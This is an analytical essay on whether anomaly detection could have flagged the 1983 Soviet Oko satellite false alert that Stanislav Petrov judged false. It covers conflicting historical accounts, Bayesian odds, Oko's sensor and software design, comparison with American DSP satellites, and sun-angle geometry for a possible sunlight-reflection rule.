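# Whether machine anomaly detection could have flagged the 1983 Oko false alert

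## The 1983 alert and the question it leaves

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko (Russian for "eye") wrongly reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental ballistic missiles. The duty officer at Oko's command centre, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, and investigators later traced it to sunlight that clouds had reflected into a satellite's infrared sensor. The Soviet authorities kept the episode secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. It has since become a stock example in arguments over nuclear warning, and lately over artificial intelligence, because a person caught a computer's error. Whether a better computer could also have caught it depends on the data it has and what its users want it to do.

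The Soviet Union built Oko to give its leaders more time to decide how to respond to a missile attack. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the radars along the Soviet border could detect warheads only after they had climbed above the horizon, which left at most 15 minutes. Satellites that detected the launches themselves might extend this to 30. *Зона ответственности* (Pozdeev, 2019), a Russian volume on the missile and space defence forces, reprints the recollections of their commander, Colonel General Yuri Votintsev. He wrote that Oko went on combat duty in reduced form in 1978 and in full in 1982, and that its performance still left much to be desired.

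Political tensions that month made an attack easy to believe. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and NATO was preparing Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in Europe. According to a case study by Chatham House, the London policy institute, Soviet intelligence officers had been collecting signs of an American first strike since 1981. Their reports were often exaggerated, and each batch increased the demand for more.

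### The night at Serpukhov-15

Oko's command centre was in Serpukhov-15, a closed military settlement south of Moscow. Petrov, then 44, was a software engineer covering for a sick colleague that night. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, who spent most of his time adjusting Oko's programs and took regular 12-hour shifts at the centre to stay familiar with the system. The official papers stayed secret, so the chronology of the night comes mainly from interviews he gave years later.

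The alert began with a report of one missile. The interview behind the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) comes closest to a minute-by-minute account. A siren howled, and a large backlit screen showed the word "launch" in red. Oko's computer gave the report its highest reliability grade. Petrov sat and stared for some seconds. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), *Peace Magazine*'s partial reprint of the Spectrum article by Forden, Podvig and Postol, includes an editors' note quoting what he told the *Washington Post* reporter David Hoffman, that he and his crew spent 15 seconds "in a state of shock". According to the Sun Journal, he then shouted into an intercom for the crew to take their seats and get on with their work.

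A minute after the first alarm, the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for a third, a fourth and a fifth. The computer's message changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

The sources are less clear about what Petrov checked than about what he saw. According to Chatham House, he compared the readings of other Oko satellites and found that they matched the first warning. This is hard to reconcile with the account by Forden and colleagues, who describe satellites that took turns, with only Cosmos 1382 watching the American missile fields at that hour. If they are right, the readings he compared probably did not include a second view of the launch sites. Bad weather ruled out a visual check. A separate group of operators, whom the BBC calls satellite radar operators, told him they had registered no missiles. By his own account, the rules treated those operators as a support service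 and required him to decide from the computer readouts.

Petrov's account of this last point varied. PIR Center, a Russian think tank sceptical of the whole legend, notes that in some interviews he said he had been forbidden to use the operators' information, while in others he said he had based his decision on its absence.

Petrov decided quickly. He told the TASS news agency that he had telephoned his command after two minutes, while the note in *Peace Magazine* puts the decision at just under five. According to Russia Matters, he had ten minutes to decide. Over the years he offered several reasons: nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, the ground radars showed nothing, he knew that Oko had flaws, and the alert looked suspiciously clean for a signal that had to pass nearly thirty checks. He rang the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he said in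 Time's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017), "I thought the chances were 50-50 that the warnings were real." He felt sure only 23 minutes later, when there had been no explosion.

### Where the accounts conflict

In the popular story, Petrov kept the alert to himself. The BBC article first says that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but later says that he telephoned headquarters to report a fault. Both statements can perhaps be true if "reporting" means confirming an attack, but they leave open whether anyone above him knew of the alert before he called.

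The Russian officers whose recollections Pozdeev collected disagree about how far the false alert went. Votintsev wrote that Petrov analysed the situation at once and did not let the false information reach the next level up, the command post of the missile-attack warning system. Major General Nikolai Sobinov, who commanded Petrov's unit and arrived at the centre that night after the report, says that the unit's command post did pass on a detection of single missile launches, and that Petrov then told the warning-system command post it was false. A third general, Yevgeny Gavrilin, sat on an inquiry into a false alert of the highest danger level and recalls that the crews kept it within the warning system, so it never reached the country's main command posts. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on the GlobalSecurity website, agrees with Sobinov that the alert reached the warning-system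 command post and with Gavrilin that it did not reach the country's main command posts.

In Western accounts, the alert went, or may have gone, higher up the chain of command. Russia Matters says the alerts went automatically to the General Staff, which directed the Soviet armed forces. Forden and colleagues call this possible because, in Petrov's later account, the General Staff seemed to be calling him for more information.

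Of these witnesses, Sobinov was closest to the event, and his version fits Petrov's memory of a telephone call. So most likely the alert left Serpukhov-15 by itself and Petrov's verdict followed within minutes. It is still unclear whether the General Staff saw anything.

Votintsev dates the false alert to July 1983 and describes a mass launch, while Sobinov describes single missiles on the night of 25–26 September. At least one other semi-official Russian history also gives July. Since Votintsev names Petrov as the duty officer, he is almost certainly describing the September alert and misremembering the month. It is less clear which alert Gavrilin describes. He gives no date and names a different chairman of the inquiry than Votintsev does. He also remembers that Oko's general designer was on leave, whereas Sobinov says the designer was arriving for a meeting. Gavrilin may be describing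 one of the other false alerts.

Sources disagree even on whether Petrov broke his orders. The BBC says he breached his instructions. PIR Center says a duty officer's job was only to pass the signal on, not to analyse it. Forden and colleagues say his centre existed to validate the satellites' warnings. Sobinov told Votintsev on the spot that Petrov and the crew had acted correctly under the written instruction. As the officer responsible for them, Sobinov had an interest in saying so, but he also knew the instruction. Petrov did receive a reprimand, but it was for mistakes in the logbook.

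### What hung on the report

Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command who met Petrov, called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. He argued that by the autumn of 1983 the whole Soviet Union, not only its leader Yuri Andropov or the KGB, was geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly. In that state, its leaders would have fired back if their own warning centre had told them missiles were coming.

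Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who wrote the Spectrum article with two others, disputed this account in 2022. He thinks it assumes that the Soviet Union followed launch on warning, meaning it was ready to fire its missiles on sensor reports alone, before any warhead had exploded. The United States worked that way, and people assume that everyone did. Soviet planners had instead built their forces to absorb a strike and then retaliate with what survived. In the 1980s they were moving towards "launch under attack", in which they would fire missiles not yet hit while the attack was still going on. Podvig argues that under either plan, the leadership would have waited for nuclear detonations on Soviet soil before launching.

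Podvig also counts at least three levels of assessment above the centre that ran the satellites: the command centre of the early-warning army, that of the Air Defence Forces, and the General Staff. He is certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false. If all of them had failed, the most drastic step open to the General Staff and the political leaders would have been a preliminary command, which made the forces able to retaliate without launching anything.

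Podvig seems to have the stronger argument about Soviet posture. He can name the commands and what each one did, and Chatham House also concludes that the posture was launch under attack, although elsewhere it writes of hair-trigger alert and of how easily the false alarm could have led to war. Blair's point about the mood of the leadership is a separate one, and evidence about the command system can't answer it. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of foreign counter-intelligence at the KGB, feared that leaders who believed an attack was coming might decide to strike first, and neither posture rules that out. Podvig concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or kept silent.

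How useful a better machine would have been depends on whether Blair or Podvig is right. In Blair's view it would have been nearly the last barrier, as Petrov was, while Podvig's account would make it one more filter in a series that already had several.

### False alarms, missed attacks and odds

A warning system can fail by reporting an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or by failing to report a real one (a missed attack). The part of the system that sorts signals into "launch" and "not a launch" is a classifier. Engineers can write its rules by hand, as Oko's designers did, or let a program learn them from examples. Most classifiers reduce their input to a single number, such as the brightness of a spot or a score, and raise the alarm when that number passes a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, and a lower one does the reverse. To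 reduce both errors, designers need better evidence or a better way of interpreting it.

How far an alarm should move anyone's belief depends on its likelihood ratio: how probable the alarm is if an attack is real, divided by how probable it is if there is none. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, says what to do with that number:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

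Suppose one in 200 of a shop's customers steals something, so the odds of theft are 1 to 199. The scanner at the door beeps for 90 per cent of thieves and for 3 per cent of honest customers, because a tag has stayed on or a keyring sets it off. Its likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 3, or 30. A beep therefore multiplies the odds of theft by 30, to 30 to 199, which is a probability of about 13 per cent. Although the scanner is good, most of the people it stops are honest, because thieves are rare.

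A second beep multiplies the odds by 30 again only if it is independent of the first. If the customer walks back through the same gate with the same keyring, the gate will beep again whether or not she is a thief, so the guard learns almost nothing. Similarly, five launch reports from one satellite, viewing the same clouds in the same sunlight, could all come from a single error.

Surprise nuclear attacks are very rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that before the siren a Soviet officer put the odds of an American attack during his shift at 1 to 10,000. To end at even odds, as Petrov says he did, he would have to judge everything he saw, including both the alarms and the reasons for doubt, to be 10,000 times more probable in an attack than on a quiet night. The probability in an attack is easy to estimate, since a system built to detect launches should detect them. The probability on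 a quiet night is harder to estimate because it depends on how often sunlight, clouds or faulty software produce five launch reports of the highest grade when nobody has launched anything, and in September 1983 Oko had been fully on duty for less than a year. To do better than Oko's computer, a machine would have needed, above all, a better estimate of this second probability.

### What "could have" means

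On 1 October 2026, at the annual meeting of the Valdai Discussion Club, Vladimir Putin used the story of Petrov and the five missiles to compare human judgement with algorithms. Mamrov (2026), in *Путин, говоря об ИИ в армии, напомнил подвиг советского ракетчика Петрова*, quotes him as saying that any algorithm would have classified the signal as an unambiguous reason for a retaliatory launch, whereas an experienced officer doubted it and was right. Putin's term for the launch, *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, means launch under attack. *Человек против алгоритма* (Life.ru, 2026) reports him as saying that a human being cannot match a machine's speed but has intuition and can make decisions that are not obvious and prove to be the only right ones.

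Some analysts instead expect AI to reduce errors of this sort. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) acknowledges that AI seems to offer some benefits in assessing complex situations, but says that nobody can be certain of its assessments without seeing how it reached them.

Putin's sentence is true of the algorithm that Oko ran. As a claim about any algorithm, it is very strong, and a single counterexample would refute it. Chatham House suggests a possible counterexample when it remarks that programmers could write the number of incoming missiles into a warning system's rules, though it adds that programmers cannot foresee every case. Putin's sentence also conflates detecting a launch with deciding whether to retaliate. Oko's computer was responsible only for detection, which a program can do well or badly without making any decision about retaliation.

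Whether some other algorithm "could have" flagged the alert depends on what one holds fixed. The strictest reading allows only the hardware and knowledge of 1983: Soviet computers of the time, the sensors already in orbit, and what Oko's designers knew or could have worked out about sunlight and clouds. On this reading, a check counts only if the designers could have written it before 26 September.

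A looser reading keeps the data but allows modern methods. The question is then how a present-day learning system would classify the alert, given only the signals that Oko had recorded by that night. Later data must be excluded. Forden and colleagues note that by 2000 the Russians had gathered more than 15 years of observations of natural phenomena that could confuse their sensors, and a program trained on those observations would have information about false alerts that was not available that night.

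In the loosest reading, the sensors are replaced too. The question is then whether a warning system with today's satellites, radars and software would avoid such a false alarm, or recognize it as false if it occurred. A yes would be useful to anyone who runs such a system now, but it wouldn't show what was possible in 1983. People who disagree about whether AI could have caught the error often have different readings in mind.

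A machine that detects an anomaly in an alert can flag it, which means sending it on with a warning that something looks wrong, or suppress it, so that nobody further up sees it. In a false alarm, the two have much the same result, provided that someone heeds the flag. In a real attack, a mistaken flag takes up time while people look again, but a mistaken suppression leaves the leadership unaware until the radars pick up the warheads, with 15 minutes left instead of the 30 that the satellites were there to provide. A machine therefore needs far stronger evidence to suppress an alert than to flag one. Petrov's own evidence, at even odds, justified a flag, but he reported a false alarm because, as he told Time, he did not want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war.

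## How the Oko system turned infrared light into a launch report

By the time Petrov saw the word "launch", a computer had already classified the signal. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that Oko processed its satellites' data automatically, that an algorithm raised the alarm, and that the designers took particular pride in having computers, rather than people, assess the signal. Petrov was therefore disagreeing with the output of a classifier whose rules engineers had written by hand. Any claim that a better classifier would have done his job has to start from what this one got wrong.

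Only part of how it worked is on record, and specialists have inferred much of the rest from the satellites' orbits and from physics.

### From the plume to the sensor

The plume of hot gas behind a rocket radiates strongly in the infrared, with peaks at wavelengths near 2.7 and 4.5 micrometres. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, calculated that a plume emits enough energy for a fairly ordinary detector to register. The difficulty is distinguishing the plume from other bright sources, above all sunlight reflected by clouds and the ground.

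Oko's designers tried to avoid this problem through their choice of viewpoint. Their satellites looked at the edge of the Earth's disc from far off to the side, so that a rising rocket would show against black space. For this to work, the line of sight has to clear the cloud tops behind the missile, which means that the satellite must stand low in the sky as seen from the missile. The greatest permissible elevation, α, follows from

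cos α = (R + height of the cloud tops) / (R + height at burnout)

where R is the Earth's radius, 6,378 km, and burnout is the point at which the rocket's engines stop. With cloud tops at 10 km and burnout at 200 km, the fraction is 6,388/6,578, which gives an angle of about 14 degrees. Podvig works with a limit of 12 to 15.

The satellites used Molniya orbits to hold such a low angle for hours. These orbits are long ellipses on which a satellite lingers high over the northern hemisphere. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, puts the highest point at about 39,700 km and says each satellite could usefully watch the American missile bases for about six hours a day.

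The same article describes a telescope with a mirror of about 50 cm, which focused light on a solid-state infrared sensor, and small engines that kept the telescope pointed. Smaller telescopes gave the operators a separate wide-angle view. The sensor is less well documented, and Podvig can say only that it was "linear or matrix", meaning a single row of light-sensitive elements or a grid. His 1994 article uses informed estimates to reconstruct a plausible version, with a row of about 2,000 elements, each a tenth of a millimetre wide, covering 10 degrees along the Earth's edge. Across the edge, the telescope needed a view of only about a tenth of a degree. He also assumed that the main detector worked at 2.7 micrometres and that two others, at 4.5 micrometres and in visible light, helped reduce false alarms.

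If they are roughly right, the design left little margin for aiming error. At a distance of 40,000 km, a tenth of a degree spans about 70 km, so a small error could bring cloud tops into an image that should have shown only space. The satellites also viewed the land almost edge-on, so a strip some 3,000 km wide shrank to a line. Podvig concludes that the satellites could provide very little information about where a missile had started or where it was heading. The computer probably had little more to work with than a bright point near the horizon and how it changed over time.

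### From the sensor to the siren

The satellites sent their images to Serpukhov-15 in real time. Forden and colleagues believe that the Soviet engineers did essentially all the processing on the ground, whereas the Americans did part of it in orbit. Votintsev, in the volume Pozdeev compiled, mentions a computer program on board the satellite, but when he lists where the designers looked for faults, he singles out the "combat program" at the command post.

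According to Votintsev, that program had to report a launch with high confidence within two or three minutes. Each day the satellites observed thousands of aircraft taking off with their afterburners lit, and at night they observed the brightly lit territory of the United States. Solar flares and a satellite's passage from sunlight into the Earth's shadow also caused unpredictable disturbances. The designers therefore knew that many things besides a launch could produce a bright signal, and that changes in light caused trouble.

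The rules the program used to separate these cases are not public, but Podvig gives "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch" as examples of the threat levels that the warning system distinguished. The message on Petrov's screen changed from "launch" to "missile strike" because the alert moved up a level as reports accumulated. This kind of rule makes sense if each report represents a separate missile, but it turns a single mistake into a more serious warning when all the reports have the same cause. Nothing known about the program suggests that it looked for a common cause.

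The warning system could already mark a report as weak, at least at a higher level. Lieutenant General Vladimir Strelnikov, the first commander of the early-warning army, recalls in Pozdeev's volume that on the displays of the main warning command post the signal "Attention" meant a ballistic missile detected with insufficient reliability. (At the radar sites the same word meant that the target display was full, until the army objected and the designers changed the equipment.) The September alert did not qualify for the command post's "Attention" signal because Oko's computer had graded it as highly reliable.

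The warning went automatically from the command posts to special displays, called Krokus, at the headquarters of the Supreme High Command and of the armed services. Podvig infers that the first alarm in September 1983 probably went all the way up this chain to the General Staff. An earlier mishap gives this some support. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode during a demonstration for a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The simulated Chinese attack set off an alarm at every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. That alarm came from a radar rather than Oko, but both reported through the same army.

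### An unfinished system

Oko had a poor record by 1983. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days, according to Podvig. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 satellites had destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. Of the two satellites launched that year before the false alert, the first, launched in April, blew up in August, and the second, launched in July, never reached its working orbit. Seven satellites were working in September.

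These losses also left the designers with less experience. Until early 1981 the satellites flew on tracks about 30 degrees too far west to see launches from the American missile bases. Podvig thinks they were used to practise detecting test launches from Vandenberg in California, although in 1994 he thought they were mainly watching Soviet launch sites. Controllers moved them into their final positions in February and March 1981. September 1983 was therefore only Oko's third September watching the missile fields, and Cosmos 1382, launched in June 1982, had been in orbit for only one earlier September.

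Podvig says that software problems, as well as spacecraft failures, plagued the whole programme, and that the 1983 alarm was later attributed to software that could not handle reflections of the Sun. In his 2025 account, the investigating commission reportedly found that the program had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. Votintsev also blamed software, but he described an unfinished program for operating under heightened solar activity, which sounds more like flares than reflections.

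The Register's *The day a computer glitch nearly caused World War III* gives a more specific version, in which the computer was supposed to filter out reflections but the engineers had set its parameters wrongly. If so, the designers had foreseen this error but tuned the filter badly. This account needs better sourcing, since the article does not say where it got the detail and wrongly calls Oko's satellites geostationary. Russia Matters adds that the program was rewritten after the alarm to filter such signals more effectively, which is consistent with either a badly tuned filter or a missing one.

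These accounts differ, but they all blame the false alert on the program that interpreted the signal, and none describes a broken sensor or a corrupted message.

### What the checks and the grade could certify

In a 2004 *Moscow News* interview quoted by The Register, Petrov said that the crew followed a procedure he had written and checked all the systems "on 30 levels, one after another", and that every report came back correct. Podvig likewise says that the crew examined the equipment and software and found no malfunction. In other interviews, however, Petrov spoke of nearly thirty checks that the signal itself had to pass, so it is unclear whether the 30 levels tested the systems or the signal.

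Equipment checks can show that the sensor responds to light, the link delivers the data intact and the computer produces the expected output from a known input. All of this was probably true on 26 September. Infrared light did reach the sensor, and the program applied its rules to it. But such checks cannot test whether the program interprets a genuine signal correctly, just as pressing the test button on a smoke alarm, however many times, cannot show whether smoke comes from a fire or from burnt toast. They are still useful for finding other errors. A check on the computer's operating mode, for example, would have exposed the training run of January 1978.

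If the thirty levels were tests of the signal, passing them could have shown that it did not look like anything the designers had thought to exclude. But thirty tests that screen out aircraft, city lights and electronic noise may all let a mirror-like reflection through. All thirty would also have used the same light from the same satellite, so passing the thirtieth would add little to passing the first.

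The reliability grade had a similar weakness. The computer's method for calculating it is not publicly known, but the grade most likely measured how well the signal matched what the designers expected of a rocket plume. A good match means that a launch would probably produce such a signal. The designers' ability to judge how probable the signal was without a launch depended on which other causes they had studied.

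How strongly the highest grade pointed to a launch depends on what else could have caused the signal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nine real launches in ten would earn that grade, but only one burst of electronic noise in 100,000 would. The likelihood ratio for a launch over noise would be 90,000, which is very strong evidence. If half of all mirror-like reflections would also earn the grade, the ratio for a launch over a reflection would be 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, which hardly separates the two. The computer could therefore have graded the report as designed and still given Petrov almost no information about whether he was seeing a reflection, the alternative that mattered. A bright, clean reflection might even have scored higher than a real missile partly hidden by haze.

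### How American satellites discarded false signals

The United States faced the same problem with its Defense Support Program (DSP) satellites, the first of which it launched in 1970. Forden and colleagues describe how DSP sorted its signals, and comparing the two systems can help show what Oko lacked. Their description dates from 2000, so some of it may overstate what DSP satellites could do in 1983. For instance, they put the DSP sensor at about 6,000 pixels, while Podvig gives a figure of 2,000, citing a 1985 trade magazine.

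A DSP satellite in geostationary orbit stays over one point on the equator and observes the whole visible disc of the Earth. It spins once every 10 seconds, and its tilted telescope sweeps a row of pixels across the disc. Each pixel records the light from squares roughly 1 km across.

The detectors accept only narrow bands around 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide in the air absorb. Sunlight reflected by low clouds passes down and back up through the lower atmosphere, so little of it reaches the detectors. The same absorption hides a missile until it reaches 10 to 15 km, about a minute after launch. Forden and colleagues think that Soviet engineers used these bands too, so Oko probably had this filtering. But it would not have helped much if, as they suspect, the clouds over Montana that day were high, with little air above them to absorb the light.

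Next, an onboard digital filter removes the part of the background whose brightness changes gradually as a pixel sweeps across the scene, such as a broad sheet of evenly lit cloud. A small, intense reflection has sharp edges, as a plume does, so it stays in the data however many scans it persists. The satellite then sends everything that remains above a threshold to the ground, including false signals such as a reflection strong enough to imitate a missile. Oko had no equivalent filter in orbit, if its processing was indeed all on the ground. Its ground computers could in principle have run one, but it would not have caught this error.

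In the last step, DSP's processing compares the light from each bright square with what the same square gave off 10 seconds earlier and 10 seconds later. A real missile has usually moved into another square in that time, while most natural sources have hardly moved, so the system discards sources that stayed in place. This is the only step in the chain that would have removed a reflection that stayed in one place for several scans.

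Under either of two reconstructions of Oko, its ground station received a steady supply of images in 1983 that a computer could have compared in the same way. From drawings of Russian satellites, Forden and colleagues infer that a rotating mirror swept the scene across the sensor, probably once every three or four seconds. They were writing about geostationary satellites, but according to Podvig, the Soviet Union's first operational ones, launched from 1984, were the same model as those in Molniya orbits. Podvig's own 1994 reconstruction has no scanning, because such a narrow strip can be watched continuously.

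The movement would also have been large enough to measure. In Podvig's reconstruction, each element of the sensor covers about 4 km at a distance of 40,000 km. A missile that reaches 200 km in about three minutes climbs at more than 1 km a second on average. It would rise by roughly one element in four seconds and two or three elements in ten seconds, while a reflection from a cloud would stay at the Earth's edge. Waiting for a few more scans would have used well under a minute of the two or three minutes the designers had.

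Whether Oko's program made such a comparison is unknown. If it did not, this is the most obvious omission in the chain. But it may have made one that was too simple. Forden and colleagues suggest that the five reports came one after another as different clouds began to reflect the light. If one patch of cloud faded while its neighbour lit up, a test that checked only whether the bright spot had left its square would count this as movement. A stricter test, using elementary geometry and no machine learning, would try to fit the successive positions to the path of a climbing, accelerating rocket. Flashes scattered along the cloud tops would fail it.

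Because the Soviet engineers processed their data on the ground, they could have added either test without changing the satellites. They could also keep a detailed record of the Earth's background, which DSP discarded in orbit, and try out new rules on it. Forden and colleagues consider this a big advantage of the Soviet approach, though the engineers had had little time to use it by September 1983.

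## Whether software could have predicted the sunlight reflection

Oko's programmers could also have written a check that, unlike a test for movement, did not examine the signal. Almanacs give the sun's position years ahead, so if sunlight on cloud caused the false alert, the computer could have calculated in advance the hours when this might happen and lowered the grade of any report that arrived then. Whether such a check would have caught the alert of 26 September depends on where the sun was, and the usual account of its position does not quite match the calculations.

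### How a cloud can outshine a rocket

Most surfaces, including white paper and the top of a thick cloud, reflect sunlight diffusely, scattering it in every direction, so an observer in any one place receives only a small share. A mirror or a still lake reflects sunlight in one direction, at the angle it arrived, and an observer in the right spot sees an image of the sun. Physicists call this specular reflection, and the flash is a sun glint. Because the sun's disc is only half a degree wide, a perfect mirror at the right angle looks about 46,000 times as bright as a perfectly white matt surface in the same sunlight. No cloud is a perfect mirror, but one that behaved like a mirror over a thousandth of its surface would look more than 40 times brighter than usual.

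Oko's edge-on view should have helped the air absorb ordinary reflections because, as Forden and colleagues explain, light from near the Earth's edge takes a long slanting path through the lower atmosphere. The air absorbs less of the light reflected by high cloud. At 10 km, air pressure is about a quarter of its sea-level value and nearly all the water vapour lies below, so light from cloud tops at that height passes through far less absorbing gas. The edge-on view can also make reflections brighter, since surfaces reflect most strongly when light arrives and leaves at a shallow angle, as a lake does under a low sun.

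### The line from the satellite to the sun

The standard explanation of the false alert is that high clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite, Cosmos 1382. According to Forden and colleagues, scattered high clouds lay above Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which they call the main American missile field. Near the autumn equinox, the sun could line up with the satellite and the missile fields, which made such a reflection possible. Forden and colleagues write that a line from Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom into space would have met the sun when the siren sounded.

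They call this a guess and cite no weather record for the clouds. Later versions sound more certain without adding much evidence. Podvig's 2002 remark about the software and reflections, for instance, cites a paper by Forden for an analysis of the incident. In Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008), Forden presents specular reflection as the established cause.

The sun's position is easy to check. Soviet clocks stayed on summer time until 1 October, which put Moscow four hours ahead of Greenwich. Accounts commonly time the first siren at 00:15, which was 20:15 Greenwich time on 25 September and a quarter past two in the afternoon by Montana's clocks. The sun had crossed the meridian at Malmstrom 58 minutes earlier. At 15 degrees an hour, it had moved about 14.5 degrees past it. Its height h above the horizon follows from

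sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

where φ is the latitude (47.5 degrees), δ is the sun's angle north or south of the equator (−0.9 degrees on that date) and H is the 14.5 degrees. This gives

sin h = 0.737 × (−0.016) + 0.676 × 1.000 × 0.968 = 0.643

so the sun stood 40 degrees up, a little west of south.

The satellite, Malmstrom and the sun could not have been in a straight line. A satellite that watches the Earth's edge sees Malmstrom along a line almost level with the ground there, so the sun would have to be on the horizon to lie on that line. Even if the time given for the siren is wrong by an hour either way, the sun was still between 35 and 42 degrees up.

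The satellite, Malmstrom and the sun line up much better on a map than in three dimensions. The launch time in Podvig's table of satellites and the slow drift of the orbit put Cosmos 1382 very roughly two hours short of its highest point when the siren sounded. From Malmstrom it would have been about 3 degrees above the horizon to the north-north-east, on a bearing of 24 degrees. The sun was almost exactly opposite, on a bearing of 199 degrees. The line from the satellite through Malmstrom therefore points towards the sun on the compass but passes some 43 degrees below it. Forden and his co-authors may have meant the compass direction.

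Their figures for the orbit also need correcting. They place Cosmos 1382 almost 32,000 km up and just reaching its highest point, and the same three authors give the orbit's lowest point as 1,200 km and its period as 12 hours. An orbit with those high and low points would take about 9.6 hours. Podvig's figures of 39,700 km and 600 km do give a 12-hour period. In his orbit, a satellite climbs past 32,000 km nearly three hours before its highest point, so 32,000 km may have been Cosmos 1382's true height at that moment, mislabelled as its maximum. Archived American tracking data for September 1983 could show where it was.

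### What kind of reflection would fit

With the sun 40 degrees above the horizon and the satellite at 3, a level mirror would have reflected the light above the satellite. The reflecting surface would have needed to tilt about 19 degrees towards the satellite. If Cosmos 1382 was at its highest point, the tilt rises to about 35 degrees, because the sun and the satellite would not have been directly opposite each other. Flat ice crystals, the most mirror-like part of a high cloud, float nearly level, and few would tilt that far. The sloping side of a tall cloud might, though it is a poorer mirror. Clouds also scatter more light forwards than backwards, even without mirror-like reflection, which would have sent somewhat more light towards the satellite.

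The equinox matters less than the standard account suggests. In the weeks around it, the sun sets almost due west, so a satellite due east of the missile fields faces the setting sun. An Oko satellite reached roughly that position about three hours after its highest point, but sunset in Montana came at about five in the morning Moscow time, five hours after the siren. For a satellite at its highest point, the sun comes closest to the line of sight in December, when it passes within about 5 degrees, compared with 28 degrees at its closest in late September.

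Forden's example picture of glint supports the same conclusion. One of the first American SBIRS satellites, the successors to DSP, photographed a rocket launch from California in November 2006. The clouds near the Earth's edge were far brighter than in a similar picture taken at local noon in June 2008. Forden's article attributes this to the sun, Earth and satellite being almost exactly aligned. The 2006 picture also combines several minutes of images, which exaggerates the brightness of everything that stayed still. The Petrov alert came at about 1 p.m. solar time, so its lighting was closer to that of the dimmer picture.

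The explanation also depends on the date. The alert much more likely happened in September, but some Russian accounts give July. If they were right, the sun would have been about 60 degrees high at that hour and the equinox would have been irrelevant.

Prediction is also difficult because the geometry hardly changes from one day to the next. At the equinox, the sun's path shifts by about 0.4 degrees a day, and each satellite returns to the same place about four minutes earlier each day. Cosmos 1382 must have seen nearly the same lighting on 24 and 25 September. If the angles alone were enough to cause a false alert, Oko should have raised one on those nights too. The weather must have been the less common condition, and nobody has published what it was.

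Sunlight probably misled the program. The Soviet commission reportedly blamed difficult lighting, and no other explanation has comparable support. High cloud over Montana is plausible. The exact alignment at the equinox is the weakest part of the account, although it makes the event sound like a rare astronomical event that a computer could have looked up.

### A rule that needs no learning

To write the rule, a programmer needs three directions, all of which Oko's ground station had or could compute. The date and time give the direction of the sun. Tracking data give the position of the satellite, and the pointing of the telescope gives the direction of the bright spot. For every scan the program then computes the angle θ between the line of sight, continued past the bright spot, and the sun:

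cos θ = −(s · v)

Here s and v are arrows of length one from the bright spot to the sun and to the satellite, and the dot means multiplying their matching components and adding the results. When θ is zero, the sun is directly behind the spot. If θ is below a chosen limit and the sun is up at the spot, the program marks the report as doubtful. The calculation takes a few dozen multiplications, which a 1983 pocket calculator could do.

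Choosing the limit is the hard part. The table gives the hours per day during which the rule would mark reports from Malmstrom as doubtful. It assumes a satellite at the highest point of its orbit, which Podvig's 1994 article puts above 35 degrees north and 10 degrees east. In a full constellation, the satellites take turns so that one is fairly near that point all day.

| Limit on θ | Late September | Late December | Late June |
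|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | none | 1.6 hours | none |
| 30° | 1.3 hours | 2.8 hours | none |
| 50° | 5.3 hours | 4.3 hours | none |
| 60° | 6.1 hours | 5.0 hours | 4.2 hours |

On the night of the alert, θ was about 43 degrees, or 46 if the satellite was at its highest point. A programmer worried about the sun being directly behind the target would have set a limit of perhaps 15 or 20 degrees, and the rule would have accepted all five reports. Flagging them would have required a limit of about 50 degrees, which in late September would have flagged every report from Malmstrom from shortly after noon until sunset. To choose that limit, the programmer would have had to know already that clouds could look like a missile with the sun so far from the line of sight. However, if Forden and his colleagues were right about the alignment, a narrow limit would have been enough.

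A rule to avoid direct sunlight can greatly reduce the time a satellite has to watch the missile bases. Podvig calculated that at the latitude of the American bases, the bearing of the setting sun varies between about 235 degrees in December and 305 in June. A satellite that stays below a bearing of 55 degrees, as seen from the bases, therefore never has the sun shining straight into its telescope. One satellite he examined could see the missile base at Grand Forks for about eight hours a day, but its bearing was above 55 degrees for the last five. Using only the safe part of the pass can cut the viewing time to between 160 and 180 minutes.

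Nine satellites at 160 minutes each cover exactly 24 hours, but the seven working in September 1983 would have covered only 18 hours and 40 minutes. Applying the limit all the time would have left more than five hours a day without a satellite in a safe position. But Podvig notes that direct sunlight affects only the one or two satellites that pass their highest point around sunset. Computing the sun's angle for every scan avoids most of the loss, because it discounts a satellite only while the sun is in the way.

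The United States tracked Oko's satellites, so it could have done the same calculation and worked out to the minute when such a rule would apply. If it had attacked then, Soviet commanders would have received a warning marked as doubtful. If they had responded by waiting for the radars, they would have lost the extra warning time Oko was meant to provide. A wider limit would give an attacker more time in which to launch, and a 50-degree limit would cover most of an autumn afternoon.

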